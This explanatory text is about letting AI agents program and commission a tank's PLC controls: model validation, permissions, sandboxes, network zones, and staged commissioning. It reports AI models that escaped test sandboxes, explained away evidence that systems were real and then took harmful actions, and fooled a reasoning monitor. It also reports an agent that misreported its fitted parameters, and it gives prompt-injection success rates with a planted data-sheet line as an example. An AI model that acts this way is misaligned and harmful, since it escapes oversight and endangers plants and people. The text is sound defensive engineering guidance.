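To find out whether a model matches the plant, the owner has to compare it with measurements. For the tank, engineers could record the commands sent to P1 and V1 and the measured level during several fills with water. They would use some recordings to set the model's parameters, then feed the commands from the remaining recordings into the model and compare the level it predicts with the recorded level.

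In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave agents descriptions and measurements of four simulated devices and a real switching magnet, and had them build models of these from a standard component library. Two of the 16 combinations of language model and agent software solved all four simulated devices in every attempt, and seven never produced a model that matched the measurements.

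Frochte and Schmidt accepted a model of a simulated device if its root-mean-square error was at most √2 times the sensor noise. At that limit, the model's own error is as large as the noise, because the squares of the two add up. If LT1's readings scatter by 5 millimetres, the simulated level may differ from the recorded one by about 7 millimetres.

In 39 of the 58 failed deliveries by the better models, the error exceeded the limit even on the data the agent had used for fitting. The original instructions gave the noise level but not the limit. On three of the most troublesome combinations of task and model, stating the limit raised the success rate from none of nine runs to 13 of 24. The owner should also recalculate the error from the delivered file. One agent reported parameters within 0.1% of the true values but left its starting values in the file, which gave an error 750 times the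 noise level.

A model can fit the data and still break the laws of physics. One agent modelled a battery-powered motor and matched every measurement it was given to within 1.03 times the noise. The model's error also stayed within the limit on five experiments the agent had not seen. Yet in 20 seconds the simulated motor turned 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy into 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy. The agent had fitted two different values for a constant that must be the same in two equations, and errors in other parameters compensated for the difference. Comparing the energy going in with the energy coming out exposes the error.

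The engineers can make a similar mistake when modelling the tank. The level rises by 2 millimetres a second whether 10 litres a second flow into a tank of 5 square metres or 20 litres a second flow into one of 10 square metres, so the engineers can't tell which is right from recordings of P1 filling the tank. If the real area is 5 square metres and the model uses 10, a road tanker delivering 10 cubic metres through another pipe raises the real level by 2 metres but the modelled level by 1. The engineers should therefore take the area from the tank's drawing and check the flow with a meter.

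A model is also reliable only within the range of its data. When Frochte and Schmidt tripled the force on a simulated sled, some of the models that had passed still matched, but one was off by 1,035 times the noise. The original measurements hadn't fully determined the sled's friction. Data from normal fills likewise don't show how quickly a sticking V1 closes or how the level behaves above 4 metres, so the fault tests need their own measurements.

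For the real magnet, Frochte and Schmidt compared nine features, including closing times and peak speeds. A timing shift of a fraction of a millisecond can produce a large error at a sharp edge without making the model less useful. Comparing features also suits V1, where the time from the command to the switch signal matters more than the exact movement in between.

More detailed simulation can supply some of the missing data. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira simulated two automatic vehicles in narrow aisles, including collisions and congestion, and found that parts took an average of 983 seconds to pass through the system. A model with fixed travel times gave 787 seconds. A simple model adjusted to match the detailed one gave 986 seconds and ran far faster. But they had no measurements from real vehicles, so the detailed simulation is itself unvalidated.

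Before installation, the tank's owner can use the data sheets for LT1 and P1 and, if the supplier has one, a test record for V1. The first recordings of the complete system come from the water fills on site. If V1 takes 14 seconds there instead of the model's 8, the engineers have to correct the model and repeat the random fills and the fault tests that involve V1.

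## Limiting what the agent can reach and change

If a test fails because V1 takes 14 seconds to open, an agent can make it pass by changing the program, lengthening the alarm delay, editing the plant model or loosening the property. A longer alarm delay may be the right fix, but if the agent can decide that alone, the test no longer constrains it. The owner therefore has to decide what the agent may read, write and run. An instruction in the agent's prompt can't enforce those limits, because the agent may misread or ignore it.

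### Permissions at each stage

The agent needs different access as the work moves towards the plant:

| Stage | What the agent needs | What it must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Read documents, write drafts | Write access to approved limits and properties |
| Coding | Read the library, write to a working copy | Write access to the library or the rule settings |
| Simulation | Run the compiler and tests, read the results | Write access to acceptance tests, plant model or recorded verdicts |
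| Test on a spare controller | Download to that controller | Any route to the plant |
| Release | Submit a finished file | The signing key or a connection to the live controller |
| Commissioning | Read live values, request steps from a fixed list | Permission to force signals, bypass interlocks or reset trips |
| Operation | Read exported data | Standing access to any controller |

An agent that builds the plant model or drafts properties needs write access while it does so. The owner freezes both before the acceptance runs, and any later change needs approval again.

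The agent never needs to write to the safety controller. If it drafts the XV1 logic, it submits a file like any other. It also never needs to silence an alarm in the running plant. Operator displays need the same protection. The security company Trend Micro reports that in attacks on American infrastructure in 2026, intruders altered displays so that staff could see nothing wrong.

The agent's code can have more access than the agent. A PLC program can send network messages to other controllers, so an agent with no connection to the safety PLC could still write a filling program that changes a value there. The safety PLC has to reject such changes, whoever wrote the program.

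### The four levels of the Fraunhofer design

Kersting and Benndorf gave their assistant for the disc-sorting plant four levels of access. At the first level, the assistant only gives advice. At the second, it writes code when the engineer asks. At the third, the engineer starts the compiler, and at the fourth, the engineer confirms deployment to the PLC. The assistant can't move up a level by itself.

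In their example, the engineer asks for a sequence of discs, compiles the program, asks a question about the black disc and compiles again. The engineer then triggers the download, chooses to delete the latches and stored variables, and starts the PLC.

Deleting the stored values may be harmless on a sorting machine, but on a safety PLC after the tank's trip, it could let XV1 reopen without a reset, as a power failure can. An engineer who confirms a deployment is therefore deciding that the version and the controller are correct, that the plant is in a suitable state, and that the stored values can be deleted. An engineer in the room would also notice a colleague reaching into the machine.

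### What replaces the engineer's confirmation

A digital signature can identify which version of a program should go into the controller. After the program passes every required check, a separate checking service calculates the signature from the file's hash and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the service approved exactly this file, but not that the checks were good. The agent must never hold the secret key, or it could approve its own work.

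A release service can take over the choice of controller and moment. It should be ordinary software without a language model, and the only software with permission to change the live program. For the tank, it would:

1. verify the signature and the identity of the controller;
2. confirm that P1 is off, V1 is closed and no trip is active;
3. download the program and apply a fixed rule for each stored value;
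4. read the program back and compare it with the signed file;
5. leave the pump disabled until the start-up checks have passed.

An older PLC may be unable to check a program's signature itself. It would then accept a program from any computer that can reach it, so the network has to block every route to the PLC except the one through the service. The service also can't detect whether someone is reaching into the machine, so the owner still needs a lock on the motor's power supply during the work. The person doing the work removes the lock afterwards.

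Many controllers also have a physical key switch. In the "run" position, the PLC executes its program but rejects changes to it. The FBI (2026) advises owners of Rockwell controllers to keep the switch there. According to a separate FBI notice, malware called TRITON attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in 2017. An analysis published by the US Senate Energy Committee found that the key was in "program" during operation, and that the "run" position would have prevented arbitrary changes to the logic.

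The switch works only if people use it, and Efficient Plant (2024), a maintenance magazine, reports that staff routinely leave it in "program" or "remote" to save the walk to the cabinet. Weekly improvements from an agent would make that more tempting. The magazine cites advice to alert operators whenever a PLC is not in run mode. The person turning the key doesn't need to have read the code, because they decide only whether the plant may change now. The switch would add little protection against a compromised release service if that service could turn it electrically.

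The key also leaves some data open to change, because operators need to enter setpoints while the plant runs. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a harmful goal and network access to real PLCs that controlled simulated processes. In 75 of 240 runs, the agents sustained the harm by writing data alone. The PLC should therefore accept only the few values that operators need to change, and only within fixed limits. Those values don't need to include the tank's 4-metre stop level.

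### The Rockwell and NVIDIA sandbox

The sandbox in Rockwell Automation's December 2026 demonstration denies all access by default, then allows the agent only the files, credentials, systems and network destinations that an approved task requires. OpenShell, the software that runs the sandbox, enforces these limits outside the agent, so the agent cannot gain access to the plant network just by deciding it needs it. OpenShell can also block and record attempts to exceed the limits.

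How much this protects a PLC depends on the settings. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that OpenShell can inspect individual requests in common web protocols. For other protocols, it checks only the destination, the port and the program that opened the connection. PLC protocols generally fall into the second group. If the owner lets the agent's software connect to a controller to read LT1, OpenShell can't distinguish that read from a program download over the same connection. The live controller should therefore not be on the list of allowed destinations.

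Two default settings are also too lenient for unattended work. When a web request breaks a rule, OpenShell logs it but lets it through until somebody switches the rule to enforcement. If the operating system doesn't support the file restrictions, the sandbox issues a warning and starts without them, though NVIDIA offers a stricter setting that stops the start-up instead. When an agent requests a new destination, OpenShell blocks the request and asks an operator, whose approval widens the running sandbox's access. A plant without reviewers has to refuse these requests.

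An agent can also get around a sound sandbox through the software it operates. Rockwell ran the agent alongside Studio 5000, its PLC programming software. If an agent can operate that software, and the software has its own connection to the PLC, the agent can use it to perform the download. The agent's copy of Studio 5000 should have no route to the plant.

EconoTimes notes that the companies also published no figures for latency, uptime or productivity. Rockwell's announcement doesn't include test results for the sandbox itself, such as the share of escape attempts it stopped. Those results would matter because sandboxes can have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

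### When an agent takes the live plant for a simulation

An engineering agent works mostly with simulated equipment. The simulated controller runs the same project as the real one, with the same signal names and often the same network address. The agent has less evidence to tell the two controllers apart as the simulation improves.

Suppose the agent believes it is testing and forces LT1's signal to 8 milliamps, as in the second step of the forced-input test. If the controller is live and the tank already holds 4 metres of liquid, the program opens V1 and starts P1. The liquid then rises at 2 millimetres a second and reaches the trip level after five minutes, even though every command would have been correct in a test.

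In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents in which models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July Anthropic had described the first three incidents mainly as operational failures. After closer study it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and by pursuing the task recklessly.

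In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the systems were staged. When Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but largely carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the long task had apparently made the model worse at judging whether systems were real.

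Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company over the network. An engineering agent could reason the same way about a live PLC in its list of devices.

These models had instructions to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. An agent that programs a tank's controls has no such instructions, but it is constantly told that its equipment is simulated. The behaviour also persists in newer models. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5.

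The connection has to keep the agent off the live plant, even if the agent believes it is working on a test system. The test network should have no cable or configured route to the plant. Test accounts should not work on live controllers. Each controller should prove its identity with its own key, because two controllers can share an address. Before each series of tests, the owner should try to reach the live controller from the agent's account and confirm that the attempt fails. Anthropic writes that checking all internet access paths beforehand would have helped it find its configuration error sooner, and that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

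A second AI that reads the agent's reasoning is weaker protection than a monitor that watches for connections to the plant network, because the reasoning can mislead the second AI but can't affect the network alarm. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

### Hostile text in documents

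Agents read manuals, data sheets, supplier lists and comments in old programs, and any of these can contain text that someone planted to influence the agent, an attack called prompt injection. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested it on six industrial document tasks, such as turning a data sheet into a standard product record. Of 3,000 attacks on five language models, 65.1 percent succeeded. When the researchers hid the text in the source document instead of adding it to the prompt, 57.0 percent succeeded.

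More than 80 percent of the attacks succeeded against three small open models, compared with 55.8 percent against GPT-4o and 10.7 percent against a Claude Sonnet model. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions often failed. False information worked best, succeeding in every trial with GPT-4o and in 45 percent of trials with Claude. Watson and colleagues suggest that models accept it because correcting a value looks like normal work. The tasks involved no PLC code, and stronger models may resist better.

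In the tank example, an attacker could plant the line "Range corrected to 0–4 metres" in LT1's data sheet. This would mislead both the agent and anyone who wrote the stop-level property from the same file. The property's author should therefore get the data sheet directly from the manufacturer or read the range from the transmitter itself.

The owner can also limit the harm from hostile text in outside documents. One agent could read the documents and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as address, unit and range. Another agent, which never sees the documents, could write the program from the form. A false number could still get through, but a field that accepts only a number of metres would reject an instruction to switch off a check.

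### Altered libraries and hidden logic

A changed library block can affect every program that uses it. The July 22 update to FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) added guidance on finding malicious changes in the reusable code modules of Rockwell programs. An agent that builds a thousand valve controls from one altered block would copy the change into all of them. The library should be read-only for the agent, and the checking service should compare each block's hash with an approved list. The agent also shouldn't download missing packages by itself. The package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

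A logic bomb is malicious code that stays inactive until a trigger occurs, such as a particular date or sensor value. Random test fills will probably miss it, because its author chooses a trigger that doesn't occur in normal operation. Model checking can find it, but only if the model contains the code. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+*, found that their own checker left out the contents of custom function blocks in ladder programs, so it couldn't distinguish a clean program from an altered one.

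They added a layer, ESBMC-LLB, that translates the blocks' contents, detects loops that would hang the controller and traces each block's outputs into the rest of the program. It found these shares of the altered programs:

| Test set | Found |
|---|---|
| Public set of ladder programs | 30 of 30 |
| Generated programs with yes-or-no and integer logic | 155 of 155 |
| Water treatment programs with analogue values | 149 of 150 |
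| Later version with nonlinear arithmetic | 73 of 150 |

It raised no false alarms on the first three sets, and in the public set it recovered the trigger of every bomb. In the last set, the solver ran out of time on the programs it missed. A gate that rejects every program that gets no definite answer would have stopped those, but it would also reject some clean ones.

The water treatment results depend on a mode that approximates code the tool can't translate exactly. The stricter mode found only 75 of the 150 in the first version and none in the second, partly because it drops some of that code. An unattended gate should therefore also reject any program that the checker hasn't fully translated.

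The method finds only code that hangs the controller or violates a stated property. Hidden code that keeps V1 open above 4 metres violates the stop-level property, whatever triggers it, but code that only falsifies the level on the operator's display violates none of the tank's six properties. Dantas and colleagues suggest comparing a suspect program's outputs with those of a trusted version, but leave this to future work. They assume that the attacker can't alter the checker or the properties, which is another reason to keep both out of the agent's reach.

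### Zones around the engineering workstation

An engineering workstation traditionally holds the source code, the compiler, the passwords and a connection to the controllers. It therefore combines most of the permissions that need to be kept separate when a process runs unattended. Trend Micro reports that attackers in 2026 used legitimate engineering software to connect to exposed PLCs, just as an authorised technician would. If a controller accepts connections from anyone with the right software, it can't distinguish an engineer from an intruder or an agent.

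IEC 62443, the security series for control systems, divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, the controlled connections between them. For the tank, the zones could look like this:

| Zone | Contents | Permitted connections |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent, working copy, compiler, simulated controller | Submits files to the checking zone and receives results |
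| Checking | Properties, acceptance tests, plant model, signing key | Sends signed files to the release zone |
| Release | Release service | Changes programs in the control zone |
| Control | PLC, LT1, P1, V1, operator display | Sends measurements out |
| Safety | High-high switch, trip logic, XV1 | Reports its status and accepts no commands from other zones |

Even the release service has no access to the safety zone. If the trip runs on a safety PLC, a technician changes its program on site, using the key and a computer that the agent can't reach.

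CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the control network so that AI systems don't need lasting access to that network. Any new remote connection should go through the plant's existing intermediate network or jump host, a guarded computer that all remote users must connect through. They also advise giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and machines. If the agent worked under an engineer's account, the logs wouldn't show which of them had changed V1's alarm.

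Technicians will still need an emergency account for repairing the program when the release service is down. The account's password should not be stored on any computer the agent can use. After a repair, the program in the controller no longer matches the signed file, so the release service should compare the two regularly and raise an alarm when they differ. The repaired version then has to pass the same checks as one from the agent.

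## Commissioning the real plant

P1 may turn backwards even if the release service loads exactly the program that passed every check, because the code checks and the simulation both assume that every wire, motor and valve matches the drawings. Commissioning tests that assumption on real equipment, which can injure people if the assumption is false.

Start-ups are also more dangerous than normal operation. In March 2005, an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery while operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) cites two estimates of the added risk. The oil company Amoco found in 15 years of its own records that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups as in normal operation, and an industry body estimated that they were five times as likely.

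### From inspection to product

In the standard IEC's *Control systems in the process industry* (2024), a loop is all the hardware and software that measures or controls one quantity, from the sensor to the operator's display. Technicians check each loop after installation. Cold commissioning follows, with water or another harmless substance, and then hot commissioning with the real chemicals. IEC calls the loop checks the "last systematic check" of the control system. The standard describes what to test but not how, so the owner has to write the procedure and the pass criteria. For the tank, they could look like this:

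| Step | Evidence | Passes if | Safe state after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Photographs, wiring tests, pressure test of the pipes | Devices and terminals match the drawings and nothing leaks | Power stays off |
| Power-up | Supply voltages, program read back from the controller | Voltages are within limits, the program matches the signed file, all outputs are off | Power off |
| Signals | Pressure applied to LT1 at several points, switches operated by hand | LT1 reads within 5 centimetres, each switch changes only its own signal | Motor power locked off, valves closed |
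| Valves | Commands, travel times, observed positions | Both valves move fully, V1 confirms within 10 seconds, XV1 closes when it loses power | Valve power off, XV1 closed by its spring |
| Motor | Direction, current, response to stop commands | P1's motor turns the right way and every stop works | Motor power locked off |
| Interlocks and trip | A fill requested with V1 held shut, the high-high float lifted by hand | P1 stays off in the first test; XV1 closes and P1 loses power in the second | Motor power locked off, XV1 closed |
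| Water | Dipstick, flow meter, complete fills | Levels agree within 5 centimetres, filling stops at 4 metres, the trip acts at 4.6 | P1 off, XV1 closed, tank drained if it leaks |
| Product | The same readings, plus density and gas detectors | The same limits hold for ten fills in a row | P1 off, XV1 closed, people stay away |

The commissioning order keeps energy out of the plant until the devices that can stop it have worked at least once. Nobody should run P1 before its stop button works, or let in a flammable liquid before XV1 has closed in response to a real high level. If nobody is supervising, the safe state has to hold without further decisions, so the safe states in the table rely on locks and springs.

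IEC leaves the owner to specify the condition of a loop after its check. This matters for LT1 because a technician closes a small isolation valve between the tank and the transmitter before applying test pressure. If the technician forgets to reopen the valve, LT1 will have passed its test but won't be able to measure the level. The water trial would expose the mistake.

### Faults in wires, motors and valves

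Suppose V1 has a switch at each end of its travel and an electrician has swapped the two switches' wires, so `V1IsOpen` is true when the valve is closed. When filling begins, the program immediately starts P1 against the closed valve. It stops P1 as soon as V1 leaves its closed position, so the tank never fills. A loop check finds this within minutes, because someone moves V1 by hand and watches which signal changes.

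An agent that knows only that the tank doesn't fill could make it fill by reversing the signal in the program, but P1 would then start with V1 barely open. If an electrician later corrected the wires, P1 would run against the closed valve and stop once V1 was fully open. A wiring fault therefore has to be fixed in the wiring, and any program change during commissioning has to go through the earlier checks again.

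A three-phase motor turns backwards if two of its three supply wires are swapped. If P1 is a centrifugal pump, it still pushes liquid forwards when it runs in reverse, but much less. The controller's inputs still show a running motor and a rising level. At half the normal flow, a fill from 1.5 to 4 metres takes 42 minutes instead of 21, and a program that only waits for the level to reach 4 metres reports no fault. Technicians usually check the direction before coupling the motor to the pump, by running it for a second or two and watching which way the shaft turns.

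A valve can also fail to move when commanded. In the weeks before the Texas City explosion, operators tried twice to move a pressure control valve from the control board, and only their colleagues outside could see that it didn't move. They reported this to a supervisor, who still signed that all control valves had passed their tests. A position switch helps, but it is often mounted on the actuator. If the shaft between V1's actuator and the valve has broken, the switch indicates that V1 has opened when it hasn't, and only a flow measurement or a look inside the pipe would reveal the fault.

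### The transmitter and the high-high switch

Suppose no earlier stage has found the error in the signal list, so the program still converts LT1's current using a range of 0 to 4 metres instead of the correct 0 to 5. For the first fills, the team has also put a temporary high limit of 3.8 metres into the program. At a true level of 4.5 metres, the program computes 3.6 and keeps filling. The limit would act only at a true level of 4.75 metres, but the high-high switch closes XV1 before then, at 4.6.

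The loop check reveals the fault before any liquid enters the tank, if the technician applies the pressures of several different levels:

| Simulated level | Current from LT1 | Correct reading | Reading with the wrong range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 4 mA | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1.25 m | 8 mA | 1.25 m | 1.0 m |
| 2.5 m | 12 mA | 2.5 m | 2.0 m |
| 4.5 m | 18.4 mA | 4.5 m | 3.6 m |
| 5 m | 20 mA | 5 m | 4.0 m |

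A test at zero alone would pass. The other four points miss the 5-centimetre tolerance by a wide margin, provided the correct readings come from LT1's data sheet.

A water trial can miss a wrong range, because the readings of many level transmitters depend on the density of the liquid. Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues (2020) report in *Texas City Refinery explosion* that the transmitter on the tower that overflowed was not calibrated for the density of the tower's contents. LT1 measures pressure, so its reading also depends on density. Suppose the product weighs 800 kilograms per cubic metre and someone has calibrated LT1 for it. Water weighs 1,000, so 4 metres of water exert the same pressure as 5 metres of product, and LT1 sends 20 milliamps. The program with the wrong range then displays 4.0 metres, which matches the dipstick, while a correct program displays 5.0 and appears to be wrong.

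An agent told to make the display match the dipstick would therefore change a correct range of 0 to 5 metres to 0 to 4. The water trial would pass, but the first fill with product would go too high. To prevent this, the procedure must state the expected reading for water, which here is 1.25 times the dipstick level.

None of these tests checks the high-high switch. Once the team has corrected the range, normal fills stop at 4 metres and never reach the switch, so it could be faulty from the first day without anyone noticing. Lifting the float by hand tests the contact, the wiring and XV1, but not the switch's mounting height. The team therefore has to raise the water to 4.6 metres. A person can fill most of the way with a hose through another opening, so that the agent doesn't have to override its own stop level, and then run P1 under manual control for the last few centimetres. The test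 passes if XV1 closes and P1 loses power at 4.6 metres on the dipstick. If XV1 takes 10 seconds to close, the water may rise another 2 centimetres.

At Texas City, both level measurements failed together. The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the transmitter indicated 7.9 feet when the liquid was at 158 feet. A separate alarm switch should have sounded at about 7.9 feet but stayed silent from the first fill. Nobody noticed, partly because the operators didn't know its set point. CSB reports that the board operator took the silence as confirmation that the level had fallen.

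A material balance, which compares the liquid entering the tank with the liquid leaving it, could have exposed the false reading. If P1 delivers 10 litres a second for 15 minutes and nothing flows out, 9 cubic metres have entered the tank. Its cross-section is 5 square metres, so the level must have risen by 1.8 metres. With the wrong range, the display shows a rise of only 1.44 metres. At Texas City, inflow and outflow appeared on different screens, and the start-up procedure didn't include a balance calculation. An agent could calculate the balance continuously during every fill, as long as the flow meters have passed their own loop checks.

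### Which steps an agent can do

Some of this work needs only a connection to the controller, but much of it needs test instruments, a robot or a person:

| Step | Through the controller | With instruments or robots | By people on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Compare connected devices with the hardware list | Photograph terminals, test insulation | Fit guards, isolate energy, find and seal leaks |
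| Signals | Read LT1's value and its stored range | Apply pressure from an automatic calibrator | Connect the calibrator, reopen the isolation valve |
| Valves | Send commands, time the switches | Film the stem, measure the flow | Free a jammed valve |
| Motor | Read current and speed | Measure phase order and vibration | Lock off the power, couple the pump |
| Interlocks and trip | Request a fill, record the response | Lift the float with a small actuator | Hold V1 shut, press the emergency stops |
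| Water and product | Run fills, calculate the balance | Measure the level with a separate gauge | Walk along the pipes, keep others out |

The agent can request steps but has no permission to force signals or bypass interlocks, so each test has to create the real condition that should trip the interlock. To test the pump interlock, a technician shuts off V1's air supply so that the valve can't open, and the agent requests a fill. P1's motor stays locked off for the first attempt, in case the interlock fails.

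Robots may eventually take over more of the work in the last column, but isolation will be hard to hand over. The technician who works on P1 keeps the only key to the lock on the motor's power switch, so neither a colleague nor an agent can restore the power. If software could remove the lock, the technician's safety would depend on that software. Guards also need a physical check, because a gate switch can tell the controller that the gate is closed but can't detect a gap beside it. The controller can detect a leak from falling pressure in a closed pipe, but someone still has to find the loose flange.

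Current products do even less than the second column suggests. Siemens's list of tasks for its Eigen agent includes no test of an installed wire, valve or motor.

An agent could still improve the record of the tests. The day before the Texas City explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking critical alarms because there was no time, then initialled the checks as complete. A trainee was told to sign off other steps and did so without knowing whether anyone had done them. Software that accepted an alarm check only after recording both the applied condition and the resulting alarm would have made it harder to sign off alarm checks that nobody had done. The software would also need the authority to delay startup.

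### Energising in stages

A mistake at low speed and low pressure does less damage, so the team adds energy gradually. At half speed, a centrifugal pump produces about a quarter of its full pressure, so a loose joint is more likely to drip than to spray. The team has to set the speed limit somewhere the agent can't raise it, particularly if the agent also configures the drive.

Each stage also needs an abort limit that doesn't depend on the agent or the signal under test. For the first full-speed trial, the team plans to fill the empty tank with water to 2 metres, which takes 1,000 seconds at 2 millimetres a second. A timer relay in P1's power circuit cuts the motor off after 1,100 seconds, so the water can't rise above 2.2 metres. If the loop check missed the wrong range, the program won't stop P1 until the water reaches 2.5 metres. The relay stops P1 first, and the team finds the fault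 while more than half the tank is still empty.

| Stage | Energy | Abort limit outside the agent | Next stage allowed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor uncoupled | One or two seconds of rotation | Push button that a technician must hold down | The shaft turns the right way |
| Water, half speed | A quarter of full pressure | Speed limit in the drive, timer relay | Nothing leaks and the flow is plausible |
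| Water to 2 metres, full speed | Full pressure | Timer relay at 1,100 seconds | Dipstick, balance and expected reading agree |
| Water to 4.6 metres | Full pressure | A person holding the pump's stop button | XV1 closes and P1 loses power |
| Product | Full pressure, flammable liquid | The proven trip | Ten fills stay within limits |

Before each powered stage, everyone leaves the danger zone. Each person removes their own lock, someone counts the people outside, and a switch on the gate cuts the motor power if anyone goes back in. The restart button is outside the gate, where its user can see the whole zone. Staff who need to get close, for example to read the dipstick, wait until P1 has stopped. BP's pre-startup review required managers to confirm that all non-essential people had left the unit and neighbouring units. Nobody did the review at Texas City, because the responsible coordinator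 didn't know that it applied.

The start of hot commissioning should have its own gate, at which no bypass may be active and every device on the list must respond. In August 2008, a pesticide unit at Bayer CropScience in West Virginia exploded during a restart with a recently upgraded control system. The CSB found that staff had bypassed safety interlocks and that the control board was not properly configured for the new system. One bypassed interlock was meant to keep chemical residue out of a vessel until the vessel contained clean, hot solvent. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, staff also discovered after start-up began that critical equipment and instruments were missing. A gas monitoring system was out of service, but the emergency team assumed it was working.

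An interrupted start needs its own procedure. At Texas City, the night shift filled the tower and stopped, and the day shift resumed with little more than a one-line note in the logbook. An agent can lose track in the same way if its session ends halfway through a fill. When it resumes, the agent should measure the level and read the valve positions again, then return to the beginning of the stage, regardless of what it recorded in the previous session.

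### A tested way back

If a new program version malfunctions, the team needs to restore the last good version quickly. A new plant has no good version at first, so the initial fallback is a minimal program that keeps every output off. Each time a version passes a commissioning stage, it becomes the new fallback.

The plant has to reach its safe state before anyone changes the program. For the tank, P1 turns off and XV1 closes, and then the release service loads the earlier signed file and reads it back. The team should rehearse this with water in the tank by loading a new version, returning to the earlier one and confirming that neither starts P1 by itself. They should also rehearse it once with the agent disconnected, because the agent may be the reason for the rollback.

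Restoring only the program can create a new fault. Suppose the team first deals with LT1's wrong range by setting the transmitter to 0 to 4 metres to match the program. LT1 now reads correctly up to 4 metres but can't measure above that. In the next version, the team corrects both the program and the transmitter to 0 to 5 metres. If they then have to restore the old program, the level will again read 20 percent low because the transmitter keeps its new range. The fallback therefore has to include the transmitter and drive settings, and the team has to repeat the affected loop checks whenever they return to it.

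Rolling back the control software does not remove liquid from a tank or stop a chemical reaction that has begun. In a plant that runs chemical reactions, the rollback plan must also include cooling, venting or an emergency drain, and the team has to test those before the first batch.

### What agents have done with physical equipment

Researchers in several laboratories have connected language models to real machines, but people had already installed and wired the equipment. The sorting machine that Kersting and Benndorf used at a Fraunhofer institute has one Mitsubishi controller, one conveyor belt, magazines for discs in three colours, and a station that puts inserts into the discs. Pneumatic cylinders push chrome and red discs off the belt into their boxes, and black discs drop into a third box.

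People explained the layout, started the compiler, confirmed the download and started the PLC. The published example ends when the assistant reports that the plant is executing the new sequence. Kersting and Benndorf don't report how many discs were sorted correctly, and they plan to do a quantitative evaluation later. They write that proving correct function requires hardware-in-the-loop tests or expert review. If a cylinder jammed, for example, red discs would probably end up with the black ones even though the program ran exactly as written.

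The Stuttgart experiments are larger and have more measurements. In *Towards autonomous system*, Xia, Shenoy and colleagues (2023) connected an early OpenAI model to a laboratory production system. Their instructions to the model describe a transport robot and five stations, for storage, inspection, machining, painting and laser marking. A manager agent arranges the stations' skills into a plan, and operator agents turn each skill into calls such as "dock", "load" and "undock". The agents don't write controller code. People had to retrofit the control interfaces first, which was slow because some functions worked only through the supplier's own software.

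Xia reports that 88 percent of the plans for 50 tasks ran successfully. In one example from the 2023 paper, a plan looked right but broke a rule. The instructions said that the robot carries workpieces only between the inspection, painting, machining and laser stations. When asked to move a workpiece from storage to painting, the agent produced a five-step plan that began by docking at the storage station.

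In a later experiment, language models chose control commands in response to events, and Xia compared 100 of their choices with the correct ones. GPT-4o was right in every routine case but in only 41 percent of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. In one of Xia's examples of an error, a conveyor had failed to move forward, and the model ran it in reverse to clear a possible jam when it should have alerted a supervisor. Reversing the conveyor could injure anyone already clearing the jam by hand.

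After training on examples from the same system, GPT-4o got all 100 cases right. Xia cautions that such training is useful only when the range of possible inputs is well known, which it is not during commissioning. Newer models would probably handle the exceptions better without special training. But people monitored the physical experiments continuously, and nobody tested the agents unsupervised where a wrong command could cause serious harm.

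*Agentic AI-enabled Semantic Commissioning of a Cognitive Digital Twin for Reconfigurable Manufacturing* (Liu, Xu and Polzer, 2026) describes AI agents that commission a digital copy of a plant, not the plant itself. The real cell has two industrial robots, two conveyors and a depth camera above them. The agents recognise each machine in the camera image, read its manual, find its live data and assemble a moving 3D model. When recognition is uncertain, for instance because one machine hides another, a person corrects it.

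Liu and colleagues report that this took two hours on average, compared with several weeks by hand, and call it a 95 percent reduction. A 95 percent reduction to two hours would imply only one 40-hour week by hand, but the saving is large either way. The vision system scored 97.2 percent on a measure that counts a machine as found if the predicted outline overlaps the true one by at least half. The average score under stricter overlap requirements was 73.6 percent. That may be enough to recognise a robot, but not to decide how close another machine can safely pass.

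The agents can also send control signals back to the cell, for example to change a robot's feed rate or start a safety sequence. Liu and colleagues report no measurements of how well this worked, and no tests of wiring, interlocks or trips.

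## Deciding on release when no person reviews the work

After ten good fills with product, the owner has to decide whether to put the tank into normal service. In an ordinary project, engineers have by then read the program, looked for faults, compared the logic with what they know about the plant, and taken responsibility for the result. An owner who drops the review has to get each of these from somewhere else or do without it.

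### How many faults reviewers find

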